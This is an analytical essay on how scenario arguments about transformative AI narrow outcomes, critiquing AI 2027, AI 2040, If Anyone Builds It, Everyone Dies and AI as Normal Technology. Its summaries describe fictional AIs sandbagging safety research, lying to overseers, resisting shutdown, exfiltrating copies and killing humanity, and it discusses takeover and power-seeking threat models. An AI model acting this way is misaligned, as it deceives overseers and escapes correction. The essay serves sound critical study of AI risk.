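# How scenario arguments about transformative AI narrow the range of outcomes, and where they go wrong

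## What a scenario argument is and how it removes outcomes

A scenario argument reaches a conclusion about the future by describing one or more sequences of events that could lead from the present to that outcome. Military planners and companies have long reasoned this way, and more recently so have people who write about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Many of their arguments depend on superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many also leave very few possible outcomes, such as human extinction, a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow, or material abundance.

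In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveys the methods people use to think about the future of AI. The paper borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "half pipe of doom" to describe how people focus on utopian and dystopian extremes, while few examine the outcomes in between. This criticism leaves open how probable those middle outcomes are, and writers may neglect them because they really are unlikely. To find out, a reader has to check where and why an argument rules them out.

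The outcome space is the full set of futures that an author ought to consider, whether or not they list them all. An author prunes this space by building the argument in a way that removes some outcomes from consideration, with or without giving a reason.

### What a scenario is for

The word "scenario" comes from the theatre. Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, borrowed it for his hypothetical accounts of the future, apparently because he liked its emphasis on making a story or myth. Spaniol and Rowland (2018) recount this history in *Defining scenario*. They compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and found a good deal of agreement. In their composite definition, a scenario concerns the future and the outside forces at work in it, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a narrative, and belongs to a set of alternatives. Much writing about AI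 doesn't meet that last requirement because it tells a single story. It is therefore more useful here to define a scenario loosely, as a described sequence of events leading from the present to some future state.

The valid objections to a scenario depend on its purpose. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) sorted scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target. Four uses are worth distinguishing in writing about AI.

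Some writers offer a scenario as a story, to show how a course of events could fit together coherently, without giving it a probability. For example, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. On the book's website, *One Extinction Scenario* introduces the book's narrative with the statement that it "isn't a prediction". It is fair to criticize such a story for being incoherent, but not for being improbable.

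A scenario can also be a forecast, in which case its author should give readers a probability, or at least say what is most likely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of AI overtaking humans, states "predictive accuracy" as its goal, though the team also describes it as only one of many possible futures.

Planners use scenarios to stress-test policies. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each, based mainly on whether AI progress speeds up or levels off and whether one actor or many control it. Policymakers can test policies against all ten endings and keep those that work in every one, without estimating how probable each ending is. But a policy that passes can still fail in a future the test left out. The Centre leaves out an ordinary future, holding that "there is no business-as-usual scenario" because existing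 AI is already enough to transform society. If that reason is wrong, the exercise omits a possible future in which its chosen policies could fail.

The last use is advocacy. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the United States and China acting to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The recommendation still depends on a forecast, because judging a plan means comparing it with what would happen otherwise. The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* describes that alternative as an uncontrolled surge in AI capability that "either ends the world or dooms it to permanent techno-oligarchy". Anyone who thinks a third result is likely has less reason to accept the plan, even if it is well worked out.

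Readers do not always respect these distinctions, and it is not obvious that they should. In February 2026, Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a market memo from June 2028 looking back on an economic crisis set off by AI. It opened with the words "a scenario, not a prediction". The next day the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7%. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* attributed the fall to the memo, along with worries about trade and new AI tools. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Some investors may have mistaken a story for a forecast. Others may have reasoned soundly that the memo described a bad outcome they had never considered, and that its probability was above zero.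 Either reaction could have lowered share prices, so the fall does not show which one investors had.

### Paths, endings and "something else"

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is the probability of A on the assumption that B is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the usual definition, a ratio:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Multiplying both sides by P(B) yields the product rule:

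P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A|B)

To build a conditional chain, a writer splits a claim into two or more steps, gives each step a probability assuming the earlier ones happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2035 and, if that happens, a 20% chance that its makers lose control of it. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

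The probability that two claims are both true, P(A and B), can never exceed P(A) or P(B). *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this the conjunction rule. The probability that at least one is true, P(A or B), equals P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), which is never less than P(A) or P(B). A path through the future is a series of steps that must all happen, so adding a step can't make the path more probable. An ending comes about if any of the paths leading to it happens, so its probability can't fall when another path is added.

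Probabilities also have to add up to one, which makes sense only if the list of possibilities is complete. The statisticians G. A. Barnard and Leonard Savage argued over this in a 1962 discussion, which appears in Barnard (2015), *The “catch-all” factor*. Barnard thought that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. A list of temperatures would leave out the possibility that californium turns to vapour without melting, or softens gradually like glass. An entry that covers whatever the list leaves out is called a catch-all branch. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, define it as the claim that none of the listed hypotheses is true, with no other content.

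They illustrate its use with a food inspector who believes that each dish from a careful kitchen has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella, and each dish from a careless one a 20% chance. She orders five dishes and all five test positive. If she started with even odds, the evidence favours "careless" over "careful" by 20⁵ to 1, more than three million to one. But five positives out of five are very unlikely even in a careless kitchen, about one chance in 3,000, and she realizes that the test strips may be contaminated. If she had considered only whether the kitchen was careful or careless, she would have been almost certain that it was careless, and quite possibly wrong.

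Barnard was not satisfied with Savage's remedy. Learning from evidence requires knowing how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and nobody can say how probable it is under "something else". Any probability assigned to a catch-all branch is therefore partly a guess. Savage thought the device workable only for people who can tell themselves in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable. People can usually do that when the question is the melting point of a metal, but it is much harder when the question is the effects of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project calls its own attempt at prediction "an impossible task".

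### Four ways of pruning

Writers on AI remove outcomes in at least four ways, often several at once.

1. Following only the likeliest branch at each fork. The writer chooses the most probable next event, then the most probable one after that, until the story ends. For example, someone who thinks a US–China treaty on AI unlikely in any given year describes ten years without a treaty.
2. Merging different endings under one label. For example, "loss of control" may cover both a world in which AI systems have killed everyone and a world in which people live comfortably but no longer make the important decisions.
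3. Claiming that in-between states cannot last. For example, a writer may argue that a balance among several AI powers must soon collapse, because whichever of them improves its systems fastest will overpower the others.
4. Listing no catch-all branch. For example, a writer may ask whether AI will bring extinction, dictatorship or abundance, and divide 100% among the three.

A scenario that follows the most likely branch at each step leaves out unlikely events, even when at least one of them will probably happen. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said that listing the most likely thing at each point gives a "degenerate" story. If each month carries a 3% chance of some very strange event, the most likely version of every month has no such event, so neither does the story. Yet the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. Lifland's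 team tried to correct for this, but he thought they probably did not go far enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, makes a similar point in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. It calls the story "unrealistically smooth" but notes that any particular surprise would have made it even less likely. On MIRI's reading, humans lose control at the end of 2027 in the single most likely story, while the median date for losing control is around 2030 or 2031.

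Merging outcomes under one label is harmless when the differences between them do not affect the decision. Someone deciding whether to build a system at all may reasonably treat every kind of loss of control as one outcome. The argument fails when its evidence supports only the mild outcomes under the label but its conclusion depends on the severe ones.

An argument that in-between states cannot last rules out far more outcomes than the other kinds, since a single claim can eliminate the whole middle of the outcome space. The remaining outcomes are a few attractors, states that many different paths lead into and that are hard to leave. The counterpart in probability theory is the absorbing state, which a process never leaves once it has entered. Such an argument needs a mechanism that pushes the world out of the middle. It also needs a rough timescale, because a balance of power that holds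 for two centuries before it collapses is, for most purposes, an outcome in its own right.

The missing catch-all is the hardest of the four to notice. Suppose someone's estimates were 10% for extinction, 10% for dictatorship, 20% for abundance and 60% for everything else. If the last entry is dropped and the rest are rescaled to 100%, they become 25%, 25% and 50%. The proportions among the three have not changed, so nothing looks wrong. In the 1962 discussion, the statistician Dennis Lindley defended figures of this kind as probabilities that hold on condition that nothing new turns up. This defence holds as long as people remember the condition. E. S. Pearson suggested in the same discussion that one starts out knowing it and "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

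### Five forks

A small example shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose a story about AI branches on five questions: whether progress stays fast, whether one company pulls ahead, whether governments stand aside, whether the systems acquire goals that nobody intended, and whether the company's checks miss those goals. Suppose also that the likelier answer to each question has a 70% chance, whatever the earlier answers were.

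The most likely full path takes the 70% branch all five times, so its probability is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The next most likely paths have a probability of about 7% each. A writer who follows the likelier branch at every step therefore describes the most likely single path, but there is about an 83% chance that events take a different one.

This objection to scenario arguments has an important exception. The 17% is the probability of one path through the five forks. If the ending doesn't need every fork to go the likelier way, it may be much more probable than that, depending on how many of the other 31 paths also lead to it.

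| Forks that must go the likelier way | Probability of the ending |
|---|---|
| All five | 17% |
| At least four | 53% |
| At least three | 84% |
| At least two | 97% |

Every row has the same forks, the same 70% and the same story a writer would tell. Only the claim about which paths share an ending differs, and it moves the answer from 17% to 97%. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on this exception when it argues that a few choices make any particular path very unlikely, but that the outcome can be easier to predict than the pathway "because many paths lead to the same destination". This is correct as a point of probability, but a single story, however plausible, can't settle whether it holds for superintelligence, because the story follows one path and the claim is about all the others. The claim also becomes more likely to be true but less informative as the ending is defined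 more broadly. For example, nearly every path leads to "a world that AI has greatly changed".

Pruning is still necessary. Five forks with two branches each give 32 paths, and twenty give more than a million, so anyone describing the future has to leave out nearly all of them. Often this does little harm, as when a writer ignores the possibility that every AI company on Earth shuts down next week. People who expect slow, ordinary change also prune, by assuming no upheaval each year. That may be the most likely branch every year for thirty years, but thirty such years in a row may still be improbable.

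Removing an outcome from a scenario argument is justified only if the author gives a reason to think that the outcome is improbable or that it makes no difference to the question. Someone who does not already accept the conclusion must be able to check that reason.

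## How well-known texts on AI futures arrive at a few endings

In a long narrative, an author can rule out an outcome in half a sentence. For example, in *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, China approaches the United States about an arms control treaty in August 2027, but the overtures "lead nowhere". This excludes the futures in which both countries agree early on to slow down. *AI 2027* contains many such sentences. Most are harmless because the ending doesn't depend on them, but a few determine whether humanity survives.

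### The events of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027" with four co-authors in April 2025. The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain uses its AI systems mainly to speed up AI research, so each system helps build the next. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. By March the company has Agent-3, which programs better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September it has Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

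Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend. OpenBrain mostly trained it to succeed at hard tasks, and could reward honesty only where someone could check the answers. As a result, its goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it treats the company's rules as an annoyance. One clue the safety team finds is that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to its workings, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's concerns in October, the government and the company set up a joint committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

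In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials through ordinary lobbying and good advice, and by 2028 it runs much of the economy. The United States and China stockpile robot weapons, then make peace in 2029 by replacing their AIs with a jointly designed one, which secretly serves the goals of the two it replaced. In mid-2030 the new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

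In the "slowdown" ending, which the AI Futures Project wrote second, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link between copies of Agent-4, questions them separately and catches them telling contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds new models that reason in readable English. The president merges the other leading American AI projects into OpenBrain. By April 2028 the company has a superintelligence that does what its makers want, and by 2029 there are cures for many diseases and a basic income for people without jobs. Wealth is very unequal, though, and even the richest tycoons rank below a "tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

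### One fork and what both branches share

According to AI 2027, its race ending came from asking what would happen next, period by period, then scrapping the result and starting again, without aiming for any particular ending. The slowdown ending was added later to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. The race ending is therefore a forecast, while the slowdown ending assumes a good result and describes a likely way to reach it. This method doesn't show that the two endings are the most likely futures, or that they are equally likely, though readers who see them side by side may think so.

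The endings also have more in common than their outcomes suggest.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| US–China treaty before then | None | None |
| Leading Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Later peace deal | 2029, proposed by AIs | July 2028, negotiated by AIs |
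| Humanity | Almost everyone dead in 2030 | Alive, with a few people controlling the AIs |

The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* delays superintelligence by four months. Neither ending covers a ten-year delay, a treaty that human diplomats conclude in time, or a technical obstacle that nobody can get past. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review written for MIRI, guesses that most of the scenario's authors put the chance of transformative superintelligence before 2045 well below 90%. If so, they gave more than 10% to futures that resemble neither ending.

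A critic quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* objects to another shared feature: Chinese AI is always misaligned and only American AI might turn out well, so worrying about safety becomes the same as wanting America to win. The critic regards this as slanted storytelling. *AI 2027* does explain the misalignment in its slowdown branch, where DeepCent has few alignment experts and can't pause without falling further behind. This is plausible for a company in second place, but China's being in second place is also an assumption of the scenario.

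The AI 2027 authors were open about many of the branches they dropped. In one note, they say their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027, and they think this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. The story's Agent-3 and Agent-4 reason in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people can't read. In another note, the authors accept that the first AIs to automate AI research may still think in mostly honest English, which would make their story "importantly different and more optimistic".

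This last branch, in which AI reasoning stays readable, deserves more than a note, because readable reasoning also saves people in the slowdown ending. In that ending, the company deliberately returns to readable reasoning after a close vote and gives up its lead to do so. If AI reasoning had stayed readable all along, people would have the same protection without the vote. AI 2027 mentions this third route but does not follow it to an ending.

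### From many possible futures to two

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, opens by saying that companies are racing to build AI smarter than humans, and that the team predicted in *AI 2027* that this would lead to "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". But in 2025 the team said it was depicting one of many possible futures. It said it was "not particularly attached" to the scenario, had explored many other branches, and would welcome new ones from readers.

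Part of the change is ordinary shortening, and the new sentence is only about what happens if the race continues. But it turns two illustrations into a complete list. It also relabels the slowdown ending, originally the hopeful one, as "irreversible concentration of power." In that ending, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials supervises the AI, every member can read the others' conversations with it, and the country holds a presidential election in which both parties get the same AI help. The authors clearly worry about where this leads. Still, the new label would also cover a single dictator who can never be removed, and people choosing between policies might care a great deal about the difference.

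The argument behind the sentence has two parts. If the companies fail to align their AIs, the AI Futures Project expects people to lose control as the systems become superintelligent. If the companies succeed, it expects a tiny group or one person to command the world's only army of superintelligences. These two cases cover every outcome in which somebody wins the race, but there are gaps in the reasoning from each case to its ending.

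For misalignment to lead to extinction, the AI must have both the motive and the means to kill people. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is misaligned but lacks the motive. It isn't plotting against anyone, and it mostly does its job while flattering its users. The authors would reply that a superintelligence under heavier training ends up like Agent-4. They may be right, but this is a prediction about training, and *AI 2027* calls its account of Agent-4's goals a best guess.

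Alignment leads to permanent rule only if the people in charge choose it. The authors write that such a group would be in control "for some months" and that its AIs would offer it various options, some of which amount to taking over the world. The group could therefore choose an option that does not. The two-item list omits the possibility that the group gives up power. It may be naive to expect that, but whether it would happen is a question about politics.

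Secondhand summaries sometimes include even fewer outcomes. Semafor summarized the 2025 forecast as "Humanity doesn't make it", which leaves only one. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi expected that most people who respond to such a document will never read it and will reduce it to a few sentences. Kokotajlo's own estimate is milder than the short versions suggest. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that under current conditions it was "more likely than not" that AIs would turn on us, which can still leave a large minority of the probability for other outcomes.

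### Plan A and the alternatives to it

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which postpones superintelligence by ten years. Both countries track down existing AI chips, control the supply of new ones and inspect each other's data centres. The team estimates that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips, according to the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Companies must publish their AI research. If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the data centres built under it, so that nobody can restart the race with more computers.

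AI progress then pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, while researchers and AIs work on alignment. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". That pace would still feel fast to people living through it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37.

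Alexander explains that the team had America make only good choices in this story, while every other country behaves as it realistically might, including trying to cheat. This deliberately excludes many outcomes. It is a fair way to find out what a good policy would achieve if somebody carried it out, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to do so.

For comparison, the team sketches four other courses of action. It presents them as the main ways in which the United States could respond.

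| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A: coordinated slowdown | Makes a deal with China that both sides can verify |
| B: fight China | Sabotages rival projects to buy time |
| C: burn the lead | Uses its head start to work on safety |
| D: race | Builds superintelligence as fast as it can |
| S: shut it all down | Stops the development of superintelligence |

Published estimates of Plan A's chances differ. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors gave it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. The Japanese site Timewell (2026), which reread the scenario in October, gives their estimate as 3–15% and says they consider Plan D the most likely, at 25–50%. Kokotajlo may have changed his mind in between, since a Lawfare podcast listing says he has already altered his estimate. Even at the top of both of Timewell's ranges, plans A and D add up to 65%, which leaves at least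 35% for the other three plans and anything not on the list.

Even if governments adopt Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. With the higher of the two estimates for adoption, the chance that Plan A happens and avoids catastrophe is between about 4% and 17%. So the team considers the future it describes in most detail unlikely. That is reasonable for a recommendation, but readers who remember the story better than the numbers may think this future is more likely than the team does.

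Ryan Greenblatt, one of the co-authors, had already estimated the risk of an AI takeover under an earlier version of the list, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He put it at 7% under the most cooperative plan and 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The other 25% covers every outcome without a takeover, which could be anything from a human dictatorship to widely shared prosperity, so his figures neither confirm nor refute the claim that a race leaves only two endings.

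The team's case against a long shutdown is a better example of how to rule out an outcome, because it gives a mechanism and a timescale that people can dispute. Alexander argues that an agreement to hold AI back for fifty years would probably break down before then. He cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. Meanwhile, a country that had hidden 1.5% of its computing power could reach dangerous AI on its own in somewhat more than a decade, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups do the same. But two examples are little evidence, and their lifetimes differ by a factor of ten or more. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom thezvi quotes, shares the team's fears but thinks a shutdown has a real chance. He hopes that attempting Plan A would produce evidence that convinces leaders to switch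 to a shutdown.

### The extinction story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a much darker story in Part II of their 2025 book. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which conceals its plans, gets copies of itself out of the company's control and recruits people who don't know what they are working for. Sable releases an engineered virus that causes cancer, and the survivors depend more and more on AI to treat them. Sable eventually makes itself far more intelligent and uses up the Earth for its own purposes, killing everyone.

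On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a longer book would have explored several scenarios, and they warn readers against getting "too fixated on one particular narrative". They say the story offers several options at various points to show that it ends badly whichever one the reader picks. *AI 2027* instead follows one path to a committee vote, and its two endings depend on how two members vote.

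These two texts imply different things about how much any single decision matters. If two votes can save humanity, it is worth a lot of effort to get the right people onto the committee. If every path ends in extinction once somebody builds superintelligence, the only decision that counts is whether to build it. A reviewer from MIRI, speaking personally and not for MIRI as a whole, took the second view of *AI 2027* as well, calling the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and the slowdown a collection of "wildly optimistic miracles". The reviewer dismisses the slowdown ending as improbable, which is legitimate, but that judgement depends almost entirely on how hard alignment is.

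### A forecast with the extremes left out

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so AI could transform society and still count as normal. They reject utopian and dystopian accounts that treat AI as something like a new species, able to act beyond human control.

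Narayanan and Kapoor base their view mainly on how slowly new technology is adopted. They expect the economic effects of AI to unfold over decades, because after a new method is invented, companies have to build useful products from it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Electricity took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. Adoption is even slower in areas such as medicine, where mistakes can kill.

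"AI as Normal Technology" gives three reasons for doubting that people will lose control of AI. It argues that intelligence isn't a single scale on which a machine could rise without limit, and that AI will have only a limited advantage over skilled people at tasks such as forecasting political events. It also predicts that businesses will keep people in charge, since a system nobody can control is not much use to a company.

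Narayanan and Kapoor reverse the claim that in-between states cannot last. They argue that friction keeps the world in the middle and prevents the extremes. They give a reason for their view, and it can be checked against many historical cases. But the explosive progress in *AI 2027* happens inside one company, OpenBrain, which keeps its best models to itself, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories wouldn't prevent it. To rule out that scenario, Narayanan and Kapoor also need bottlenecks within AI research. The AI Futures Project includes one in its scenario. OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a human, speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because experiments need scarce computing power. Much of the disagreement is over how much this shortage limits progress, which researchers can measure.

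Members of the two teams later wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do nearly everything people can do. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, that it may not arrive this decade, and that a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research would be bad. Both teams kept their forecasts, but each accepted that a future left out of its own best-known text was possible.

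Some sceptics doubt that much common ground exists. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom thezvi quotes, found *AI 2040* so implausible that he didn't know where to begin. He described a wide gap between people who think superintelligence "implies near-omnipotence" and people like himself who don't, and said each side baffles the other. When intuitions differ this much, each side will tend to dismiss the futures the other expects without noticing that it needs to give a reason.

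Alexander does mention the ordinary future, but he sets it aside. If AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he writes, then he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters one way or the other". But that possibility does matter when deciding whether to adopt Plan A, because the plan would require large sacrifices in a world that didn't need it. Thezvi, who expects superintelligence soon, acknowledges this more clearly, writing that anyone who doesn't expect it should "absolutely not want to implement Plan A". Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be normal.

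### What a detailed story can test

The AI Futures Project defends its scenario format with an idea it calls "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy proposal by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. The team thinks most AI policies fail this test, because the writer discovers that the policy is less likely to work than it seemed or has worse side effects. It says few people try this because scrutinizing their own plan exposes its problems, and scrutinizing a rival's is a lot of work for little gain.

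There is some evidence that the exercise works as described. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team says that it often wrote up an idea it liked and then found that it contradicted another part of the scenario. It also admits that it never found a good way to handle AI persuasion and doesn't love the heavy tax it settled on. Andy Masley, an early reader whom thezvi quotes, said he had no idea whether the assumptions about fast progress, difficult alignment and good global governance were true, but that he had trouble finding flaws in the conclusions if they were. Scrutinizing a scenario can mostly show whether its conclusions follow from its assumptions, not whether those assumptions are true.

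The test is also fair only if each plan gets similar effort. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a co-author explained that the stories for the other plans were less detailed and "trailed off, ending ambiguously". The extra detail in Plan A's story could expose more of its flaws, but it could also make the plan look more workable. A reader can't learn much about whether Plan A is better than a shutdown by comparing a long, revised scenario with a sketch.

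Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, raised the more basic objection that it is "not very hard" to design a scenario that quietly favours a particular outcome, and that adding detail makes the scenario seem more coherent than it is. In his view, Plan A stacks one disputed assumption on another and then recommends drastic measures based on them. He would rather rely on trial and error, with special precautions for a few dangers such as biological weapons. The team replied that designing a coherent scenario that favours a chosen outcome is "actually very difficult", and that Plan A allows ten more years of trial and error than a race would. It conceded that it had mixed description with recommendation more than it wanted to.

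Krier's argument about coherence is the more convincing one, and the evidence is *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* branches from a single committee meeting into one ending in which almost everyone dies and another in which poverty disappears. Writing them may have been very hard work, but if both are coherent, a reader can't use coherence to decide which to expect.

Krier also accused the team of claiming that AGI has only three possible results, namely that it will take our jobs, cement somebody's hegemony forever or get everyone killed. The team replied that it had never called the three exhaustive, and that the whole purpose of Plan A was to make a better outcome more likely. That defence is sound as far as the scenario's logic goes, but it does not answer Krier's second point. The scenario uses the three outcomes to explain why the rest of the world would readily accept a slowdown. Even if no other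 good future is possible, many governments will believe that one is, and they will act on that belief. The team responded that it expects China to see that the status quo is terrible for China. Other governments could still refuse a slowdown because they hope for something that the team has ruled out.

MIRI's reviewer admires *AI 2027* but finds its events unrealistically smooth, which he blames on the planning fallacy, the error of expecting a project to go well at every stage. He would expect shocks such as tariffs on chips, a major terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, a criminal chief executive or a sudden law from Congress. He adds that a war or strict regulation can slow things down far more than a hardware breakthrough can speed them up, so a scenario without shocks will usually be too fast.

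He treats the shocks mainly as delays, after which people lose control anyway, but they could also change the ending. In *AI 2027*, a change of two votes is enough to do that, and a war or a scandal at OpenBrain could easily move that many in either direction. Whether such events would only delay the loss of control depends on how many of the other paths also lead to it.

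## The argument that many paths lead to the same outcome

In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a weaker opponent. An observer can't predict Kasparov's moves but can predict that he will win, because the observer knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is good enough to do it. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the next turn but can expect to arrive at the airport.

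The strongest argument for expecting only a few outcomes is that many paths lead to the same one. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this argument to superintelligence, which they expect to achieve its goals whether or not it follows the path of Sable, the AI in their story.

But both examples depend on knowing the goal. The rules of chess define a win, and the visitor told the driver where to go. Nobody knows what a misaligned superintelligence would want, so the analogy shows only that it would achieve its goal, whatever that is. When Kasparov wins, his opponent also loses, but the driver can reach the airport without anyone losing. A forecast of extinction therefore needs a further argument that a superintelligence's success would mean defeat for humans, as in chess.

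In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) starts instead from what survival requires. Some developer must have a workable plan for using early AGI to prevent disaster, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem, and managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Because failing at nearly any of these could be fatal, he believes that "most of the outcome space is full of AGI ruin" and puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

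Soares accepts that these requirements are correlated, because a world competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. He therefore says that the chance of survival is at least as high as the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. This correction is fair, but it means the long list of requirements adds less to his argument than it seems to. Most of his confidence comes from a single judgement about competence, which he supports mainly with the poor American response to COVID-19.

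A commenter called titotal objected that Soares had left out the premise that an early rogue AI would be able to defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human scientific ability is an accident of evolution and far below what is possible. He noted that in Go, only a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) adds that AI could have many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that any one of them would be enough for it to outperform humans quickly. If so, ruling out one advantage does little to weaken the argument. But an AI that outperforms people at science may still be unable to defeat them. That could require building factories or winning allies, which Go does not involve.

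Writers can also use a list of routes to argue for quite different endings. *Here Are The Pathways* describes several ways in which AI could produce a totalitarian regime, including secret loyalties in AI systems, better surveillance, and AI that its makers successfully align with bad values. Someone who expects a particular ending can usually find another route to it, as political experts often do when events go against their predictions. Yudkowsky suggests a stricter habit in *disjunctions antipredictions etc*. He tries to ask whether each possibility is allowed or prohibited, and he thinks forced conclusions about the future should be rare. By that standard, an argument that many paths lead to extinction must also show what rules out every other outcome.

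### Four mechanisms and what they need

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make money would both do better with more computers, and both would fail if someone switched them off. If gaining power helps with most goals, a forecaster doesn't need to know which goal an AI has, and this fills the gap in the chess analogy.

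The argument needs several premises. The AI must pursue its goals over a long period, instead of finishing a task and stopping. It must care too little about people to leave them in control. Seizing power must also serve its goals better than cooperating, even after accounting for the risk of failure, so an AI with a small chance of winning has a reason to hold back. If all these premises hold, the AI will seek power, but extinction follows only if people are in its way or are using something it wants.

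A decisive lead could also move the world out of the middle range of outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be a government, a person or an AI. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a small lead could soon become decisive if AI progress keeps accelerating. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another. If capabilities double every year, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable. If progress speeds up until capabilities double every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable.

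This produces a singleton only if the acceleration lasts long enough and the follower cannot copy or steal the leader's work. The leader must also be willing to use its advantage, and the advantage must be great enough to overcome rivals with nuclear weapons. A factor of 64 in research ability may or may not be enough.

Competition could rule out futures in which companies and governments adopt AI cautiously, even if no competitor wins. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies that insist on human oversight will lose business to those that let AI make the decisions, and that governments face similar pressure from rival states. The argument holds only if caution is a competitive disadvantage and no authority is strong enough to impose it on everyone. Laws already impose many safety measures on whole industries, and companies pay for them because their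 competitors have to pay too.

Competition and a decisive lead can act one after the other, but they don't combine as easily as some arguments suggest. A developer so far ahead that nobody can catch it has time to be careful. A scenario in which the developer is both unstoppable and unable to slow down needs a reason why it can't slow down, such as managers who don't know how large their lead is.

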